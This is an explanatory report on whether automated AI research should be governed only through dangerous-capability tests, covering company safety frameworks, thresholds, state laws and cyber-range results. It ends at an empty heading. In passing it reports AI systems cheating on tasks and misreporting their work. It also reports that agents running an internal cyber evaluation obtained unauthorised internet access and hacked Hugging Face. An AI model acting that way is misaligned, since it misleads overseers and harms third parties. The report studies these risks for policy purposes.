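# Governing automated AI research through the dangerous capabilities it produces

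## What does the downstream approach claim?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI, from writing code and running experiments to choosing what to study. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, lists the main parts of this work as finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments on how to train models, and building the interfaces through which people use them. Much of this is software engineering, which AI systems have become good at.

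*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI companies report about how far they have automated their research and development. By Anthropic's own figures, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the approved code at the company, which develops the Claude models, in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% earlier in 2026 to 26% in August. The systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

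Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and derived a three-stage path to automation from their answers. People first work faster with AI tools, then hand over sub-tasks while keeping the overall direction, and finally AI systems run whole research cycles alone. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share does not reliably reflect opinion across the field, because only 25 of 182 invited researchers agreed to talk and the interviewers found some of them by searching for work on self-improving AI.

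The downstream approach is the view that companies and governments should govern AI research automation only through the dangerous capabilities of the systems it produces. Even if the worry about automation is fair, it does not follow that anyone should regulate the research itself. The approach relies entirely on the tests that developers already run for dangerous capabilities.

### Tests, thresholds and frameworks

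A dangerous-capability assessment is a test or study of whether a model could contribute to severe harm in one risk domain. A risk domain is a kind of severe harm that developers test for, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or an AI system acting outside human control (often called "autonomy").

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes an experiment that would settle whether a model helps non-experts produce and release a biological weapon. Testers would give determined people without relevant expertise some basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, or much more cheaply with multiple-choice questions. Karnofsky calls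 the hardest version that testers could run in principle the "limit eval". A model that fails an easier test would almost certainly fail the limit eval too, but a model that passes may still be far from dangerous.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. An early Google framework, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Thresholds can also be based on other measures, such as risk or model size, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares the options. Aviation regulators cap the estimated probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A similar cap on AI risk would be the most direct rule, but AI has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate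 the probability. Ability is easier to measure than risk, and it is more closely tied to harm than model size is.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum would use such thresholds only as a first filter. Better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less computation, and some very large models may have only benign abilities.

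A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that names risk domains, capability thresholds and the safeguards each threshold triggers. The developer tests the model before adding protections and compares the result with the threshold. Work continues if the result is below the threshold, but if it is above, the developer adds safeguards and then, in the common practice described by *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), examines what risk remains. If too much remains, the developer delays or stops. Safeguards can be ordinary engineering. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of the coding company Magic, which gives two examples: training the model to refuse harmful requests, and running classifiers over its output to detect misuse. Another safeguard is protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system,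 against theft.

The stopping requirement is less common than the other parts of the approach. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Of the twelve published policies METR counted, nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

Karnofsky dates the first major discussion of capability thresholds to late 2023. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks but had explained little about how they chose their thresholds. Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment (and, as he disclosed, married to Anthropic's president), proposed criteria for choosing them. A "tripwire" capability should connect to a plausible way of causing large harm, with either a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion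 in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards should be difficult enough to put in place that they need preparation. The capability should be described precisely enough to guide a limit eval, and it should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

He ended up with six tripwires. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons, two concerned cyberattacks and one concerned persuasion. The sixth concerned AI research itself. A model would trigger it by being able to do all the work of a top company's main capability teams at similar cost, or by dramatically speeding up progress compared with 2022–2024.

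### The argument in four claims

The downstream approach keeps Karnofsky's machinery and drops his sixth tripwire. Laid out in steps, the argument for doing so runs:

Claim 1 (harm): Faster research harms no one until it yields a system able to do harm.

Claim 2 (coverage): The existing risk domains cover the serious harms such a system could do.

Claim 3 (detection): Tests and thresholds identify the dangerous systems.

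Claim 4 (timing): They do so early enough for safeguards to be in place.

Conclusion: AI research automation needs no rules of its own.

Some companies have partly adopted the downstream approach. Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), has a threshold for automated AI research but states it in terms of the severe risks of the resulting models, such as faster development of enhanced weapons.

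The conclusion depends on every claim. If the harm claim is false, something could go badly wrong in the research even though every model passes its tests. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that people who take less and less part in the research may lose the expertise to find and fix problems. No test of a model measures that expertise. If the coverage claim is false, a model could be dangerous in a way that nobody looks for. Persuasion, for example, was on Karnofsky's list but is not among the three risk categories that Anterola and colleagues say the main companies track: cyber, biological and automated research. If detection fails, a dangerous model passes its tests. If only timing fails, the developer gets the correct result too late to act on it.

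The case for leaving research alone depends on the existing tests being enough, and a failed claim would show that they are not. It would not show that governments must regulate automation, because a gap such as a missing risk domain might only require a new test.

The word "system" is also ambiguous. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents working on an internal cyber evaluation obtained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This fits the harm claim well enough, because systems with dangerous abilities caused the damage. But nobody had released those agents for that work, so the argument is plausible only if "system" includes models in internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models, released or not, for research or other work.

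Faster AI research affects the timing claim more directly than the claims about harm, coverage and detection. Those three could each be true at any speed of progress, although new kinds of harm might appear sooner and tests might go out of date sooner. The timing claim compares the time until a model becomes dangerous with the time that safeguards take, and faster research directly shortens the first. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, warned that a burst of capability gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, in a November 2026 post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

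It was also a large part of Karnofsky's case for the sixth tripwire. A supporter of the downstream approach can fairly object that automated research does not directly harm anyone, and that people who fear weapons should test for weapons. Karnofsky answered that many risks could develop at once, leaving too little time to prepare for each once it appears. He granted that the most serious of them, AI systems with dangerous goals of their own and sudden imbalances of power, were "speculative and highly debatable".

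### Reasons to prefer it

A rule tied to harm is easier to justify than a rule tied to a way of working. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, concern risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than a billion dollars in damage, and few people need persuading that those are bad. Anterola and colleagues break the expected harm from one route of misuse into factors that a regulator and a company can argue over separately:

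E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. An AI model's contribution is the difference between this product with the model and without it, summed over all routes. For automated research, the same authors judged such an analysis infeasible because the phenomenon has no precedent, and proposed a threshold on the speed of progress instead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for proposals to measure how much of the research AI systems do, which is how to decide what value of the metric indicates excessive risk. The concern is fair, but harm-based rules have less of an advantage than the formula suggests. Anterola and colleagues also found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a numerical threshold.

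Another argument for the downstream approach is that it treats models the same however they were developed. A model that can help a novice make a weapon is equally dangerous whether people or AI agents did the research behind it, but a limit on automation would not apply to a laboratory that built such a model without any automation. Regulators would also have to decide how much AI assistance makes research "automated", which is difficult when AI systems already write most of the code.

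The approach also doesn't restrict harmless research or research that makes AI safer. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems working autonomously have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. A cap on automation would slow that work along with the rest. The strength of this argument depends on whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Nobody yet knows, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not reveal the answer.

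Finally, companies already have tests for dangerous capabilities, staff who run them and policies that attach consequences to the results. A separate regime for research would need new measurements, new thresholds and people able to judge them. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball doubts that officials could currently write safety standards that improve on what developers do, though he wants independent bodies to verify the developers' claims.

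### One model from training to release

An invented example shows how each claim applies. A developer, Northfield, tests its models on laboratory tasks related to biological weapons. It concluded that a model scoring 60 would give a novice a substantial chance of success, and it requires safeguards by the time a model reaches that score. It has set an alert at 54 to leave time to prepare. The score of its best model, including unfinished ones, has been rising by 12 points a year.

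Northfield starts training a model named Heron. Agents built on the previous model write nearly all the code and pick most of the experiments. Under the downstream approach, the harm claim means Northfield needs nobody's permission for this, since so far there is only research. The training run passes 10^25 FLOP, which brings Heron under the EU's rules for large models but doesn't show what Heron can do in biology.

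Testers then assess Heron for biological, cyber and autonomy risks. Northfield relies on the coverage claim to justify testing for nothing else. Heron scores 55 in biology and low in the other two domains. Based on the detection claim, Northfield assumes that 55 is close to what a determined user could get out of Heron, and that the danger starts at around 60.

Heron is over the alert threshold, so Northfield begins four months of work on refusal training, output monitoring and tighter security for the weights. At 12 points a year, the six points between the alert and danger thresholds take six months. Heron crossed the alert threshold a month before the test, so Northfield has five months left. It finishes the work with a month to spare and releases Heron with its safeguards on.

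If the agents double the pace to 24 points a year and the delay before the test stays at one month, the six points take three months. Two months remain after the delay, but the work still takes four, so Northfield finishes two months after its best model reaches 60. This happens even though the test is accurate and the harm is in a domain that Northfield covers. The model that reached 60 is probably Heron's successor, which no customer has seen and which is already helping to develop the next one. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal.

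In general, safeguards arrive in time only if

m / v − d ≥ s

where m is the margin between alert and danger in points, v the pace in points per month, d the delay before a test finds the crossing, and s the months that safeguards take. A higher v shrinks the first term. Defenders of the approach can reply that automation will shrink s as well. If Northfield's safeguard work also took half the time, it would finish exactly as its best model reached 60. Chan, Winter and colleagues think this could happen in largely digital domains such as cyber, where attack and defence may both move at the speed of AI systems. They are less hopeful about biology, because people must still manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time.

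Northfield could also lower the alert to 48. This would double the margin and restore its month to spare at twice the pace, but Northfield would have to know the coming pace when it set the alert. A doubling is no longer hypothetical, since METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Much larger increases are possible in theory. Chan, Winter and colleagues use estimates of the "returns to research effort", a quantity that exceeds 1 when growth in research labour outweighs diminishing returns. The central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Northfield's original six months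 would then become about 18 days, which is shorter than its testing delay. The estimates rest on limited data, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computation for experiments would prevent this acceleration.

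## Which companies, laws and commentators already follow it?

A company policy or law follows the downstream approach if automating research creates no duty under it until another risk domain is involved. This test uses the event that triggers the duty rather than the reasons for it, because people who write rules about automated research usually justify them by some later harm. Google DeepMind, for example, has a separate threshold for research but derives all its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

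### Company frameworks

In December 2025 METR listed the threats that each of twelve published frameworks covers. Six frameworks name automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic. The frameworks of Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver (a South Korean internet company) and G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi) do not. The six differ a good deal in what they require a company to do when the threat appears, which METR's list doesn't show.

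OpenAI's framework treats "AI self-improvement" as one of three tracked categories, next to cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. It requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High capability level, and during development for models that reach its Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. A model could therefore require safeguards during development because of its research ability alone, even if it scored low in biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind likewise sets separate thresholds for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Both frameworks date from 2025, and Anterola and colleagues were still working from these versions in July 2026.

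Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out in more detail what should happen once research is automated. One of its four capability thresholds covers automated research and development. Roughly, Anthropic reaches it when its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or when automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The reason given for this threshold is that automated AI research could make all the other threats on the list develop very quickly, which is close to the worry about timing.

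For that threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It also plans to research security against the best-resourced attackers, test its models' behaviour systematically, and write risk reports that at least one independent outsider reviews. None of these measures limits how much of the research AI systems may do.

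In one scenario, the threshold affects whether development continues. If Anthropic has a model that meets it, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will not promise more on its own, arguing that if it stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

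Research automation does trigger its own duties at Anthropic, mostly to monitor, report and explain. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer at this point be able to argue that no user, thief or insider could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Both arguments concern downstream harm, so a supporter of the downstream approach could accept both requirements and object only to using research progress to decide when they apply.

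That moment may be close. The policy writer Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that Anthropic, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, warned that it might "imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

A direct threshold can be as hard to test for as a downstream one. An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks of misaligned models if it had a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

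Amazon's framework is harder to classify. Its research threshold applies to AI that could do the whole job of designing, building and releasing frontier models without human researchers, but only models "that will pose severe risk", for example by speeding up work on enhanced weapons or cyberattack methods. When tests show a model has crossed a threshold, the development team must apply safeguards.

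Amazon's clause about severe risk can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a model that automates research counts only if the models it goes on to build are dangerous. Those models don't exist at the time of the test, so Amazon's testers would have to forecast what they could do. On a loose reading, any future frontier model poses severe risk, so the clause adds nothing and Amazon has an ordinary research threshold. The strict reading seems more natural, since the clause would otherwise have no purpose. It also puts Amazon close to the downstream approach, because the danger of the resulting systems is then part of the trigger as well as the reason for having one.

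Microsoft formally covers automated AI research only as part of a wider category, "advanced autonomy". Because that category expressly includes AI research, it differs mostly in name from a separate research category. xAI and Naver have no research category, but both cover loss of control, and a developer could choose to include automated research under that heading.

Meta's framework, as METR recorded it, is the clearest case of the downstream approach among the large American companies. It covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a specific attack, such as a small group of modestly skilled people completing complex laboratory work. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk. But a model that could run all of Meta's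 research unaided would not reach any threshold unless it also helped with one of those attacks. G42 has the same narrow focus, on biology and cyber.

This is only moderate evidence that Meta accepts the argument for the downstream approach. A company can leave out a category because it thinks the other categories are enough, or because it hasn't got round to adding it. METR's comparison also dates from December 2025. Anthropic alone put five new versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so the comparison is a weak guide to what any company requires a year later.

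The differences in wording would change the obligations of Northfield, the invented developer whose agents doubled its pace from 12 to 24 points a year. Suppose its models' general abilities also began improving twice as fast, and automation was the likely cause. Under Anthropic's policy, that doubling alone would meet the research threshold, which requires logging, reports and outside review. Under Meta's, Northfield would have no obligations until a model came near a dangerous level in biology or cyber. Under Amazon's, its obligations would depend on whether the agents could fully replace its researchers, and then on what its staff expected the next few models to be able to do.

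### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

The downstream approach depends on a working threshold in every serious domain. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic has none for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, described dangerous cyber abilities but left the threshold and its required safeguards to be decided later. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category with both still undecided.

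Apart from automated research, the thresholds in the July version concern help for people with basic training who want to make chemical or biological weapons, models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, and misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets. Cyberattacks by human users have no separate row. METR's list, which was based on version 2.2, does include "Cyber Operations" among the threats that Anthropic covers. Anthropic has named this domain for years without deciding what would count as too dangerous.

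Anthropic has cyber safeguards even though its scaling policy has no cyber threshold. On its model Fable 5, it runs classifiers intended to block requests for ransomware, data-wiping tools, and attacks on power, water and medical systems. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company had postponed a release to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he might extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Without a cyber threshold to require the delay, Anthropic may have acted under another document, under the threshold for misaligned systems, or simply because it thought the delay was wise. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

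The protection arrived without a stated threshold, which a supporter of the downstream approach could take as good news, but a threshold is useful because a developer sets it in advance. A company that hasn't said where the danger level is has no margin to put into the inequality from Northfield's case, so nobody can work out beforehand whether the safeguards will be ready in time.

The gap would also matter if Anthropic took the downstream approach literally and deleted its research threshold. Anthropic currently recommends that developers who reach that threshold show that no user could cause a catastrophe with their models by any route, which would include cyberattacks. Without the threshold, a rise in cyber ability would trigger nothing in the policy unless the models themselves were misaligned.

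OpenAI and Google DeepMind do have cyber thresholds, but of different kinds. OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's describes a result, namely enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet the first threshold without meeting the second. A regulator who relied on "the existing cyber assessments" would therefore be relying on two different kinds of threshold and, in a third case, on no threshold at all.

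A published threshold can also be hard to apply as written. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 on its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether any model passed the lower one. It said that the upper one, read literally, already applied to "many models", which was not the risk it had in mind. Anthropic revised the upper threshold's wording the following month, which was a reasonable correction, but until then it did not treat the threshold as crossed.

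### What the laws count as a risk

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks. According to the passage METR quotes, a framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The scope of this requirement depends largely on the definition of catastrophic risk, which uses the casualty and damage figures given earlier and covers only harm from a single incident.

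The definition also covers only certain kinds of incident. A model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Automated research is not on the list. If Northfield's agents found a training method that doubled the pace of its research, the discovery would be a catastrophic risk under the statute only if it created a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed incidents.

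The definition covers a model's development and use as well as its release, so a developer could reasonably count the risk that research agents escape its control. Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, noted that both SB 53 and New York's very similar RAISE Act extend to risks from internal use. He read their references to loss of control as a vague but clear allusion to one kind of danger from automated research. In both laws, though, loss of control is what matters legally, and automation is one possible cause.

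The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for any other "systemic" risks their models pose. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a capability that can create systemic risks, but not as one of the four risks.

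| Law or proposal | Risks covered | Where research automation falls |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear), cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the developer identifies | A possible source of these risks, with no tier of its own unless the developer identifies it as a separate risk |
| California SB 53 | Mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage from one incident involving weapons, an unsupervised attack or crime, or loss of control | Covered only if it contributes to such an incident |
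| New York RAISE Act | Very similar to SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Anthropic's proposal for legislation, June 2026 | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated research and development | A category of its own, defined by its effect on the other three |

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), the proposal in the last row, would require developers to test their most capable models for automated research and development as a separate risk. They would also have to publish a summary of the results, assess the remaining risk at least every six months and have an independent evaluator examine that assessment. But the proposal covers only automation that could "accelerate or amplify" the other three risks. Amazon's threshold is limited in much the same way, but Anthropic's proposal would require testing from the start, without anyone first having to show that automation has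 made weapons or cyberattacks more dangerous. The proposal also lists cyber operations as a risk that every large developer should test for, although Anthropic's own scaling policy has no cyber threshold.

Anthropic sets its threshold for automated research in its scaling policy, which it describes as voluntary. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. By the company's description, the framework has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. Unlike the scaling policy, it includes cyber and has no separate entry for automated research. As far as its summary shows, then, the document that the law obliges Anthropic to follow governs automated research only through the dangerous capabilities it produces.

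According to Ball's February essay, OpenAI's policies did not change when SB 53 took effect, because the company had already been publishing them voluntarily for over two years. If its existing framework is also the one it filed under SB 53, the law requires it to comply with the self-improvement category too. The law would then hold OpenAI to its research threshold but let another company drop its own, depending on which document each chose to file.

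Ball also noted that in early 2026 American law had no testing requirements specific to AI systems engineered by other AI systems, and no particular limits on what companies could do with the results of self-improvement. Legislators have adopted the structure of the downstream approach, but they may not have chosen it deliberately. If they copy the list of harms that companies already test for, they end up with that structure whether or not they have considered automated research and decided not to regulate it directly.

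### Dean Ball's partial defence

Ball mostly, though not entirely, favors governing automated AI research through the dangerous capabilities it produces. He now works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity. His November 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional responded to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Some people in AI safety said the finding made them feel physically ill. Ball does not dismiss them, but he thinks they have conflated two things.

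Ball uses the term "weak recursion" when a technology is a major input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers have always used software to write software. AI has been an input to AI research for years. He uses "strong recursion" when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as he knows, no technology has ever done this.

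Ball sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI and almost none for strong recursion. METR measured progress on "well-specified tasks", and Ball suspects that human researchers did most of the specifying, following objectives that managers had set. METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain the speed-up. Ball replies that companies have also greatly increased the computation they use to run models, which agents need to write code and design experiments. He thinks the acceleration is real, but that how far it goes depends on how much money companies can raise to pay for that computation.

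Two other sceptics whom Ball mentions, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, questioned the finding on different grounds, speaking for themselves rather than their employers. Between them, they objected that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from METR's public report and that its spending on computation was growing even faster than its models' abilities. If they are right, there is less acceleration from automation to govern. That would help the downstream approach, but their argument is about the size of the effect and doesn't show which rules would suit a large one.

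Ball accepts that the effect could be large. He thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and could make the best systems considerably more dangerous in fields such as cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design. For this reason he would require the largest companies to:

- embed outside evaluators in their development teams;
- publish incidents of misalignment or loss of control, even harmless ones;
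- maintain rigorous cybersecurity;
- be open about their safety practices and undergo audits of whether they follow them.

Ball makes the case for audits in his February Hyperdimensional essay. If a law made Walmart publish its accounts but nobody audited them, the public couldn't tell whether the figures were true. AI companies are in roughly that position with their safety policies. Audits needn't cost much either. Ball puts the average fee for a public company at under 0.1% of revenue, though he got the figure from OpenAI's coding agent and checked it only loosely. But this kind of audit only tests whether a company has followed its own policy, so an auditor at a company with Meta's 2025 framework could find perfect compliance while AI systems took over all of the research.

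Ball opposes a ban on using AI as an input to better AI, as well as rules that would halt AI progress in fields like biomedicine. One of his reasons is that the dangerous abilities are also the useful ones. A model that is better at designing chemicals may produce new materials, and a model that finds software flaws is finding ones that a hostile state could already exploit. The software point is only partly reassuring, because a flaw known to one intelligence agency is much less of a threat than one that any criminal with an AI subscription can find. His stronger reason is that every leading company's safety plan depends on AI systems to monitor agents, defend networks and study how models work, and a ban would take those tools away from the people trying to make AI safe.

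Up to this point Ball is close to the downstream approach, although evaluators inside a development team would see the research as it happened as well as the resulting model. He departs from the approach over strong recursion, in which AI systems control the development of their successors with little or no practical human oversight. He thinks this is a bad idea however useful the results might be, and he wants laws and norms worldwide to ensure that people stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact". Such a rule would directly govern how research is done. A company could break it with a model that had passed every biological, cyber and autonomy test, whereas the downstream approach would not restrict research that produced such a model.

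The distinction is sensible, but it addresses control, and much of the worry about automated research is about time. Northfield's safeguards were late because the pace of progress had doubled. They would have been just as late if a human manager had planned every experiment. The comparison with iron and railways doesn't help much, because those technologies improved over decades, which gave governments time to catch up.

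The two kinds of recursion may also be hard to tell apart in practice. Field and colleagues' interviewees described a path from AI tools to autonomous research. Ball's examples are at the two ends of that path, and companies are now somewhere in the middle. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI systems complete about a quarter of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. To apply Ball's rule there, an inspector would need to know whether the supervisors ever reject a proposal, and whether they understand the work well enough to know when they should.

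## Do biological, cyber and autonomy tests catch what faster research produces?

The company policies and state laws rely mainly on dangerous-capability assessments, so the downstream approach works only as well as tests and thresholds identify dangerous systems. Easy tests can rule out dangerous capabilities in weak models but can't show which strong models are dangerous, so developers need harder tests as models improve.

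A test is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum, and faster research makes this happen sooner. The developer can then no longer use the test to tell which of two strong models is stronger. This does little harm if the maximum score lies above the danger level, because the developer would have seen a model cross that level while scores were still spread out. If the maximum lies below the danger level, every new model gets full marks, and the developer can't tell a model just short of dangerous from one well past it.

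### Cyber

The detection claim is strongest for cyber, because testers can let a model attack a computer network and see how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network for this purpose, called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

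OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged fewer than two steps, though with a smaller budget than later models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 and never finished. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, give 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The test clearly separated models that could carry out a whole attack on a weak network from models that had not managed one.

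Ten attempts is a small sample, though. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all ten about 60% of the time, and testers would record it as unable to finish. Anterola and colleagues put Opus 4.6's chance of success at under 5% after ten failures, but ten failures can't show that, because a model with a 20% chance would also fail all ten about 11% of the time.

Test results also depend on how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) each attempt can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A model that fails a test might therefore succeed if a hostile state let it use more tokens.

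Anterola and colleagues propose a common cyber threshold based on this test. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model's rate of finishing The Last Ones, on a fixed budget, was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval was above zero. This is meant to prevent one noisy result from triggering the requirement, but with the interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail. That may be acceptable in a safety rule, since a model that has taken over a network once can evidently do it. A more worrying mistake would be to clear a model after ten failed attempts when it would have succeeded on the twentieth.

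The Last Ones also has no defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. By May, its collection of shorter cyber tasks was already too easy to do so. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had deliberately set a low token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate how long a task the best models could handle.

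AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company with much stronger security and contains no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Building it took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had done so the first time the institute used the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

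Real attacks would often be harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences: no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, AISI had switched off some of Windows' protections, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a caution from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI calls its findings a floor, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on them.

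Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra about as cleanly as a test can, but it could not separate the two Astra models by success rate. The newer Astra model was faster and cheaper, with a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 against 42.6 hours and $429. Time and cost can still rank models after success rates reach their ceiling, and they limit how many attacks someone can carry out, but they don't show what else the models could break into. Anterola and colleagues still rated The Last Ones as unsaturated in July, when the best average was 22 of 32 steps. That rating is probably out of date, given the Astra models' success against a much better defended network.

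Faster research makes it harder to keep useful tests available, because each one takes time to build. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. In November 2025 it had estimated eight months. At the February rate, by the time developers finish a test that takes five months to build, models can handle tasks about twice as long as when the work began. At double that rate, the tasks would be more than four times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already ahead of the 4.7-month trend, so designers have to build the next test for models much more capable than the current ones.

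### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

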